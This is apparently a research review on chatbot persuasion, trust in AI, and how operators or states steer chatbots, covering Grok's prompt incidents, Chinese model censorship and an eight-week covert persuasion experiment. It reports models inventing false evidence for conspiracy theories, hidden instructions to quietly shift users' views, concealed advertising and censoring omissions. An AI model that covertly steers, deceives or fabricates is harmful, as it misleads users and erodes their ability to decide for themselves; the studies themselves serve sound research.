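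Debunking is harder when an event has just happened and little is known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested chatbots within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both times, participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points more than in a control group. The conversations also worked better than a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for it.

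It is less clear whether these conversations made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no significant effect on beliefs about a later church attack, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

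Chatbots can also change economic beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an opinion they held that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Among people who saw no message about the chatbot beforehand, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Both Democrats and Republicans changed their minds.

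### Do people who trust AI change their minds more?

Jones and colleagues note that research on persuasion by language models has mostly neglected how people view the source. The 2024 conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand are a partial exception. They compared the effect across many participant characteristics, including age, education, politics and use of AI. In the main analysis, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were consistently associated with larger drops in belief.

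Even so, the chatbot evidently also persuaded people who said they had minimal trust in AI. The median estimate for them is a fall of 9.8 points, roughly 60 to 80% of the average effects in the two experiments.

The correlation also doesn't show that trust in AI caused the extra persuasion. People who trust both institutions and chatbots may be more willing to accept what anyone tells them. To test whether trust has an effect, researchers need to change what people think of the source while keeping its arguments the same.

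### The same arguments under different labels

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though everyone talked to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and other poorly supported beliefs by about 5, whichever label people saw. This rules out the idea that chatbots succeed because people consider a machine more impartial than a person. In the expert group, 21% suspected they were talking to an AI, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

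For written political messages, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise found no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. But in *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues (2025) tested 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief, and found corrections more persuasive when they were attributed to a human expert.

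A human label also made a chatbot more persuasive in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). All participants who debated a Covid conspiracy theory did so with a chatbot, but the researchers told some of them that they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by about 13 points among those told it was a human and 7 among those who knew it was an AI. Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference in persuasion.

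Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. These people's starting beliefs were similar to everyone else's, but they may have been more suspicious in general, and removing them could have made the human label look more effective than it was. If the result is right, the label can matter on some subjects. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, or that opinions of chatbots have worsened since the earlier study. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

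### A warning about political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a more direct attack on the source. Before the conversation about economics, they randomly divided participants into four groups:

- The control group saw no message.
- One group read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts.
- Another read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.
- The last group read the same partisan warning, along with facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

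Altman has given money to both Democrats and Republicans, so the researchers could do this without inventing anything. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about the million dollars he gave to Trump's inaugural fund.

The general message about bias had no detectable effect on persuasion. The partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the version with Altman reduced it by 28% (plausibly between 16% and 40%). Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

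The chatbot had the same instructions in every group but was less persuasive after the strongest warning, so people's view of the source must have affected how they judged its arguments. But about 72% of the persuasion remained, so they can't have relied entirely on thinking that the chatbot was neutral. People who were warned wrote more and argued more, as one might hope a careful reader would, but this led them to keep more of the beliefs that economists reject.

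The warning worked about equally well on people who had trusted chatbots before the experiment and people who hadn't. This doesn't mean that trust has no effect on persuasion. The result may be partly because the trust question and the warning were about different things. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked how far people trusted chatbots to give them reliable information on topics they cared about, which is mainly a question about ability, while the warning was about whose side the chatbot was on. Someone can think that a chatbot is well informed and still suspect it of choosing facts that suit the other party.

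General trust in AI also fell much less than persuasion did. The strongest warning lowered trust by 0.10 standard deviations and left agreement with the misconception 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the control group. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a warning lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Explaining what was wrong with the article did reduce its influence. A campaign that makes the public warier of AI may therefore leave people almost as easy to mislead as before.

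### Warmth and tailoring

Developers can also try to win trust through a chatbot's manner. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK decided whether a fictional city should follow its experts' advice and set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and for some participants it explained its points through their work, studies or hobbies. The underlying arguments were always the same.

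The neutral assistant that didn't tailor its explanations reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the shift about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Neither feature detectably changed people's trust in the assistant or their decisions about the budget. An assistant can therefore persuade people without warmth or tailoring, which fits the small effect of personalisation in the much larger political experiments. But people used the assistant only once, and months of friendly conversation might affect them differently.

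In each of the four groups, 54 to 60% of the people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Yazan and colleagues see this as a sign that people may defer to an AI over experts. However, the experts had no chance to reply to the assistant, and no group heard the same objections from a person, so the result may show only that unanswered objections are persuasive.

People who considered the assistant competent lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to change their decision. Those who felt emotionally secure relying on it lost less confidence in the experts. But the researchers measured both kinds of trust after the conversation, so people may have judged the assistant competent because it had persuaded them.

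### The source or the arguments?

These explanations partly overlap, because most arguments contain claims that the listener can't check. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who thinks the moon landings were fake that astronauts left reflectors on the moon, and that observatories still bounce lasers off them. The person can see that this would be good evidence, but they have only the chatbot's word that the reflectors exist. An argument full of facts persuades only someone who accepts at least some of them, so it depends on trust even if the person never thinks about the source.

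This helps reconcile the experiments. "AI" and "expert" may have worked equally well for Boissin and colleagues because participants expected both to get basic facts right. A partisan warning reduces persuasion because it gives people a reason to doubt the chatbot's choice of facts, but most people probably still don't expect it to invent them. None of these labels or warnings gave participants evidence that their particular chatbot had lied. Jones and colleagues' participants, however, were much less likely to follow an assistant after learning that its previous answers were wrong. Evidence of actual errors may therefore reduce persuasion far more than a label does, although nobody has compared the two in the same experiment.

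### True and false claims alike

If people accept facts on trust, a chatbot should be able to spread false beliefs as well as correct them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In most versions of the experiment, the model had permission to lie. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

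The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The models were not consistently better at changing average belief when they argued for the truth. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, both toward and away from a theory. For each extra standard deviation of trust, the gap in belief between people a model argued into a theory and people it argued out of one grew by 5.4 points. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, so experience with AI may offer some protection.

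Being misled didn't make people trust AI less, either. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after it had argued against one. Participants also rated the misleading arguments as stronger. (The paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments has the ratings the other way round, so it is safer to conclude only that people didn't notice they were getting worse information.)

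The truth did have some advantages. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Debunking also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media. When the researchers told people that the model had misled them and had it correct its false claims, belief fell below where it had started, though people outside an experiment may not get that correction.

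Requiring accurate claims reduced the problem but didn't remove it. GPT-4o could still raise belief in a false conclusion by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Each statement might pass a fact-check, so a user who clicked on every source could still be misled.

Costello and colleagues also instructed GPT-5.2 to argue for the theories and allowed it to invent evidence. It argued against the theories in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%, and belief in them fell by 14 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instructions in 88 to 97% of conversations. Someone who trusted all four chatbots equally could have become more or less convinced of a false theory, depending on which one they used.

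## How much influence does control of a chatbot give?

Whoever controls a chatbot can change its answers for millions of people at once, usually without their seeing the change. The persuasion experiments measured a chatbot's effect on users who were already discussing politics with it. An owner's influence also depends on how often people have such conversations and how hard the chatbot can push a view before they notice.

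### Ways to steer a chatbot

Training has the most lasting effect. A developer chooses the text a model learns from and then decides which answers to reward, and can favour a political view at either stage. The resulting bias carries over to every product built on the model, and nobody can find it by reading the model's instructions.

A government can influence a chatbot's training without controlling its developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of web text for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in over 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained a small open model further on 6,400 examples from state-scripted articles.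 Its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models also describe a government more favourably in its country's own language if that government controls the media more tightly. This result is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional.

Hidden instructions are much quicker to change. Before a user's first message, the model receives a "system prompt", text that the operator writes and can edit in minutes. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also steer its answers by writing system prompts.

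When a chatbot searches the web, its operator can influence which sources it uses. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for the instruction.

An operator can also have a chatbot leave things out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the UN's six official languages. They distinguish "hard censorship", such as refusals and error messages, from "soft censorship", where an answer omits or plays down something important. They found some censorship in every group of models, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. Omissions may be harder to notice than refusals,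 because users who don't already know the subject may not realize that anything is missing.

The operator can also influence users by suggesting topics on the chatbot's home page. Advertisers can pay for influence too. In *GenAI Advertising*, Brian Tang and colleagues (2024) tested how 179 people responded to a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its answers. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and preferred answers with hidden ones.

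### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of them was a baseball podcast's account asking for a player's statistics. The claim of genocide is false, but Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

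xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies and values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that the change had got around its review process. xAI didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on employees who edit them and have a team monitor Grok around the clock.

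SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, because chatbots can invent such accounts just as they invent references. In this case, xAI confirmed that there had been an instruction but denied approving it.

If xAI's explanation is right, any employee who can edit a chatbot's system prompt without a colleague's approval can steer the chatbot. Otherwise, the company misled the public about its part in the change. Outsiders couldn't tell which from Grok's replies, because an instruction in a system prompt has the same effect whoever wrote it.

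Controlling a chatbot's prompt doesn't guarantee control of its answers, so an owner who wants to shift opinion slightly may get an embarrassing outburst instead. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then removed the instruction. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, points out that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

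The May episode lasted only hours, partly because Grok's replies on X are public and thousands of people could compare them. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so a user who got an odd political aside in a chat about sinus treatment couldn't easily know that others were getting it too.

### Answers that a state requires

Chinese law requires companies to restrict their models' answers. Under the government's 2023 rules, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

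*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five American ones with 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations each. The questions covered subjects such as protests, dissidents and Taiwan, many of which the Chinese government is known to have censored elsewhere. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time.

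Some models gave false or misleading answers, which is worse than refusing to answer. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate who called for an end to single-party rule, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Another model, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet according to law. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models.

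The restrictions also affected a question that hardly seems political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

Learning from a censored internet is probably not the only reason Chinese models give such answers, because they refused far more often than the American models in English too, and the gap between the two groups was much larger than the gap between languages within each model. The gap between the groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill can't explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that this doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

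A later paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), reports that Chinese models refused otherwise identical requests much more often when they concerned China rather than a foreign or fictional country. The models also refused more often when a request would mobilise people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This pattern is hard to explain as a lack of knowledge, and it resembles scholars' findings that Chinese social media censorship targets collective action in particular.

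These studies measured chatbots' answers, not their effect on readers. A refusal will have little effect on someone who already knows who Liu Xiaobo was and is testing the model, but a student who has never heard of him may believe a false answer that he was a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu expect the harm to fall mostly on people like the student, who are also the least likely to notice it.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

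The best evidence on how far a chatbot's owner could shift opinion unnoticed comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, image generation and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could bring a document, written by their usual chatbot, summarising their preferences.

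For four weeks, participants used the service for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight more weeks, and paid them for each week they had at least ten conversations. A control group of 1,106 used an ordinary chatbot. A second group of 632 also used an ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The remaining 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

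Under the instruction, the chatbot was to bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. It was to mention the subject in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Another model screened the remarks, and the service deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working. Most Americans haven't thought much about it, politicians in both parties have backed similar ideas, and it comes up naturally in conversations about money and work. AI companies also have an interest in the policy, since some of their leaders see it as an answer to unemployment caused by AI.

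The table compares the quiet chatbot and the single open conversation with ordinary use. Shifts in attitude are in standard deviations (SD).

| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on $1,500 a month for all adults, treated as a ballot question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
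| Users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Users' sense that it was biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The effect of the quiet argument is barely distinguishable from zero. Its plausible range is 0 to 0.069 standard deviations on the attitude scale and −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points on the ballot-style question. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

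Arguing subtly seems to have given the chatbot very little advantage. It moved opinion about a tenth as far as the open conversation did and made the chatbot seem about a tenth as biased. On these averages, an operator who wanted more influence would have had to accept a roughly proportional rise in suspicion.

### Why the effect was so small

Many people never met the argument. Only 60% of the quiet group had any conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. If the hidden instruction had no effect on the other 40%, the average effect on those who met the topic was

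0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 SD.

This also assumes that nobody in the comparison groups encountered similar arguments. Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation. Among people who took the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

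Timing may explain some of what is left. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone in the quiet group might have read a remark about basic income weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a suitable opening for the topic in the last 24 hours. Among them, the estimated effect of actually hearing the argument was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the whole group. Taken at face value, these numbers split the tenfold gap into a factor of about two for people who never heard the argument, another two for fading, and 2.6 for a weaker message:

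2 × 2 × 2.6 ≈ 10.

The second factor is uncertain. The researchers picked out this group after the experiment, its members may differ from other users, and the estimate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24 SD.

More frequent remarks might not have changed people's views any further. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group's views moved no further than the second's. Perhaps a sentence or two in a conversation about something else is too little to change someone's mind, even when repeated.

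Four weeks of growing familiarity also did not make the chatbot highly persuasive. The effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the service beforehand and 0.021 SD among the rest. This difference is consistent with trust aiding persuasion, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Do experiments exaggerate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political conversation. Its owner can have it argue for a view quietly, which has little effect, or openly, which risks losing customers. The evidence is good for the method they tested, because the experiment was large and randomised and came much closer to ordinary use than a nine-minute debate in a survey. But they didn't fully test some of the methods available to an owner.

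One way is to suggest what to talk about. After five weeks, the quiet chatbot had brought up basic income with only a third of its group. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and economic questions to the home page. That share rose to 60% in about three weeks. Without the additions, reaching 60% would have taken 11 weeks longer. The new features contained no argument about basic income and were the same for every group, so a user would have had little reason to suspect them. An owner who controls the home page can therefore create the openings that the researchers found to be scarce.

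In a side test before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media benefits mental health and to word its web searches to find supporting evidence. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. Views moved 0.168 SD in favour of social media, about five times the main effect, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. After nine weeks the difference was 0.03 SD, which could be chance. This suggests that a chatbot's owner would have to keep returning to the subject, or raise it shortly before a vote.

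The longest-lasting effect was on what people thought scientists believe. For eight weeks, people who had used the favourable chatbot remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. They may have kept this impression of expert opinion after their own opinions had reverted.

Users who ask about politics themselves are also closer to the open condition, because the chatbot doesn't need to change the subject. Such questions are a small share of all conversations. According to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, elections and voting made up 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. Someone who has ten conversations a week at those rates would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks, but would touch on some political or social issue about every two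 weeks:

1 ÷ (10 × 0.0575) ≈ 1.7 weeks.

An owner who wanted to bias answers on every such issue would have far more chances to influence users than one who cared only about basic income. But a few users probably account for much of these conversations. They tend to follow politics closely, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

The experiment also tested only added arguments. A chatbot that leaves out a fact doesn't have to change the subject awkwardly, so users may have nothing to notice. Omission might therefore give the owner a much better trade-off between influence and suspicion. The Chinese models show that omission is practical on a large scale, although its effect on opinion is unknown.

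Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the effect. Opinions on a famous and divisive issue would probably be harder to shift than opinions on basic income. Participants knew they might encounter persuasion, and the researchers didn't train their models to persuade. Such training raised the effect by up to half in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The participants were also unusual. The team enrolled 4,423 of the 4.97 million voters it invited, fewer than one in a thousand, and about half of those in the final groups were registered Democrats.

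### When users know who is steering

Surveys found that at least a fifth of people trust chatbots but not the companies that make them. Some of these people may have thought about the company and decided that its chatbot is honest anyway. Others may never have connected the chatbot with the company. News that the company had steered its chatbot would shock the second group much more.

A small calculation shows how much suspicion should matter to a careful listener. Suppose that an honest chatbot says the evidence supports a policy 80% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Someone who starts at even odds and hears this endorsement should become 80% confident. Now suppose there is a chance s that the owner has ordered the endorsement whatever the evidence. The odds that the evidence supports the policy become

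(s + 0.8 × (1 − s)) ÷ (s + 0.2 × (1 − s)).

The listener should be about 75% confident if s is 10%, but only 60% confident if s is 50%, at which point the endorsement has lost most of its value as evidence.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning that tied ChatGPT and OpenAI's chief executive to the opposing party made the chatbot 28% less persuasive. In this example, a listener who thought there was a 16% chance of steering would discount the chatbot's answer by the same amount. People evidently make some allowance for who is behind a chatbot. But the warning was about political leanings and donations, so the experiment can't show what people would do if they learned that the company had ordered the answer in front of them. A good test would show some users the hidden instruction before the conversation and others only afterwards.

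Knowing who controls a chatbot can also raise trust in it. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Chinese users who thought well of their government gave DeepSeek higher ratings than those who didn't. Supporters of a political party might welcome a chatbot they knew leaned toward it.

People who merely sense a bias may not act on it right away. Those who used the quiet chatbot found it slightly more biased than the control group found theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD), but they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages. The rise in perceived persuasion averaged 0.13 points on a five-point scale, which could mean one person in eight raised their rating by a point and everyone else noticed nothing.

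### What competition and exposure can catch

Competition gives companies a reason not to annoy their users with propaganda. Switching is fairly easy, as the documents participants brought from their old chatbots show. But companies lose customers only over bias that customers notice and dislike, and a chatbot that flatters its users' politics could attract more of them. Competition also doesn't help where every provider is under the same pressure. In China, all registered chatbots are under the same rules, and the government blocks ChatGPT.

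Public exposure quickly stopped Grok's crude, highly visible responses in May 2025, but it didn't prevent the "MechaHitler" incident in July. The May incident was already the second that year that xAI blamed on an unauthorised change, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

By then, xAI had posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This lets outsiders link strange behaviour to a particular sentence in the prompt. However, they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and a bias that comes from training won't appear in it.

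### Published rules for models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and isn't a copy of the instructions that a chatbot receives. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both the boundaries and the application.

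Critics can hold OpenAI to a public standard like this. If ChatGPT started pushing a policy that OpenAI favours, they could point to the passages on honesty and on helping people choose for themselves. In an earlier version, from February 2025, OpenAI more explicitly told its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". But this was a default that developers could override to give their products a political stance, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. An app that another company builds on OpenAI's models may therefore give partisan answers, even though OpenAI recommends neutrality.

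The Model Spec also leaves OpenAI in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the Spec is still the only source of top-level instructions, and that neither developers nor users can override these. OpenAI can rewrite the Spec, as it did in October 2025. That version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. This is a normal goal for a business, but it could conflict with a user's interests.

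Models also don't always follow the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. OpenAI tests its models' compliance itself, with a set of tests presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Such tests can reveal accidental departures from the Spec, but a company that had deliberately steered its chatbot would be unlikely to publish the evidence.

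### Outside audits

Independent testers don't have to rely on a company's honesty. Velez and colleagues point out that persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could send it the same questions every week and look for changes. Their quiet chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an unmodified one did so in 1%, auditors would have a good chance of detecting the difference after roughly 600 conversations with each version, which software can produce in an afternoon.

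Detection would be harder if the steering depended on the user. In the experiment, the hidden instruction made the chatbot argue for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. An auditor with a new account and no known opinions might see neither argument, so audits would need accounts with realistic histories. Auditors also have to know which topics to check. Pan and Xu could detect omissions because they had lists of what the Chinese government censors, but nobody has such a list for a company's private interests.

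When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, auditors can examine the model's internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 related to alignment with the Chinese government, and sets out a test of how it affects answers to 30 sensitive questions. Some models' written reasoning is also revealing. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a line from DeepSeek R1's reasoning, "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". If a company keeps its weights secret, auditors can examine the model's internals only with the company's permission. Even open weights don't reveal a system prompt that an operator adds later.

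### Laws on manipulation and neutrality

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers a technique only if it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tricked people into giving up their savings could meet that test. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations in opinions on basic income probably wouldn't, and a regulator could hardly show which individuals had changed their minds because of the chatbot.

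The United States has no general federal requirement that chatbots be politically neutral, and the constitutional protection of free speech would probably block one. Instead, an executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. This gives companies that sell to the government a reason to avoid hidden slants, but the order doesn't cover the versions they offer to the public.

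Rules on neutrality also require someone to decide what is neutral. The American order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, which many Democrats would call a partisan choice. An official who can reject a model for bias can push its developer towards the government's views, and the developer may comply without being explicitly told to. Courts and independent auditors can limit that power in the United States and Europe. In China, the regulator that inspects chatbots before release also enforces censorship.

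## What happens to democracy when many people trust the same chatbots?

The share of people who say AI could make better decisions than their politicians is far larger than the share who use it to decide how to vote. In the Global Dialogues, 37 or 38% of participants, depending on the report, agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project asked this in three rounds, and slightly more people agreed each time.

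Use of AI in elections is lower. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September survey of a random sample of 2,140 American adults about the coming midterms. In it, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey of registered voters in which 15% said they were likely to learn about candidates from a chatbot, 68% from news articles, and 62% from conversations with friends, family or colleagues.

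More people would be comfortable with AI's help than seek it. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 37% of Americans said they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate, while 63% said they would not. Use may also be growing. In AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), only 14% thought they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the next presidential election, but the two surveys' questions differ too much for a precise comparison.

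### Polls on replacing politicians

Polls about giving political power to AI have found support ranging from 15% to more than 60%, largely because the proposals differ. In 2019, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The university's *European Tech Insights 2021* put support for AI in parliament at 51%. Its key findings described this as support for "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", but the question was about reducing the number of members and giving the spare seats to an algorithm. Respondents were also told that the algorithm would use people's data "to maximise your interests", a claim doubtful voters would want proved. Support was 66% in Spain, 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and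 75% in China.

Without that promise, Britons were much more hostile. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan to rate two proposals in November 2024, on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" averaged 1.40 in Britain, where nearly four in five people chose the lowest rating, and 2.21 in Japan. "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" averaged 2.12 in Britain, where almost half chose the lowest rating, and 2.48 in Japan.

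The most quoted American figure comes from *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (Rasmussen Reports, 2025), a poll of likely voters aged 18 to 39. The Heartland Institute, which campaigns for free markets, sponsored it. Before asking whether an advanced AI should control most public policy decisions, the pollster told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with how effective their government was and asked them to assume that AI would keep improving. Even after that introduction, more people opposed the idea (49%) than supported it.

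Support for using AI in political decisions is highest when politicians keep most of the power. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60% of people approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. Germans seem less keen. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites a survey in which only about 15% of them favoured using AI in political decisions at all.

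### Deciding well and having the right to decide

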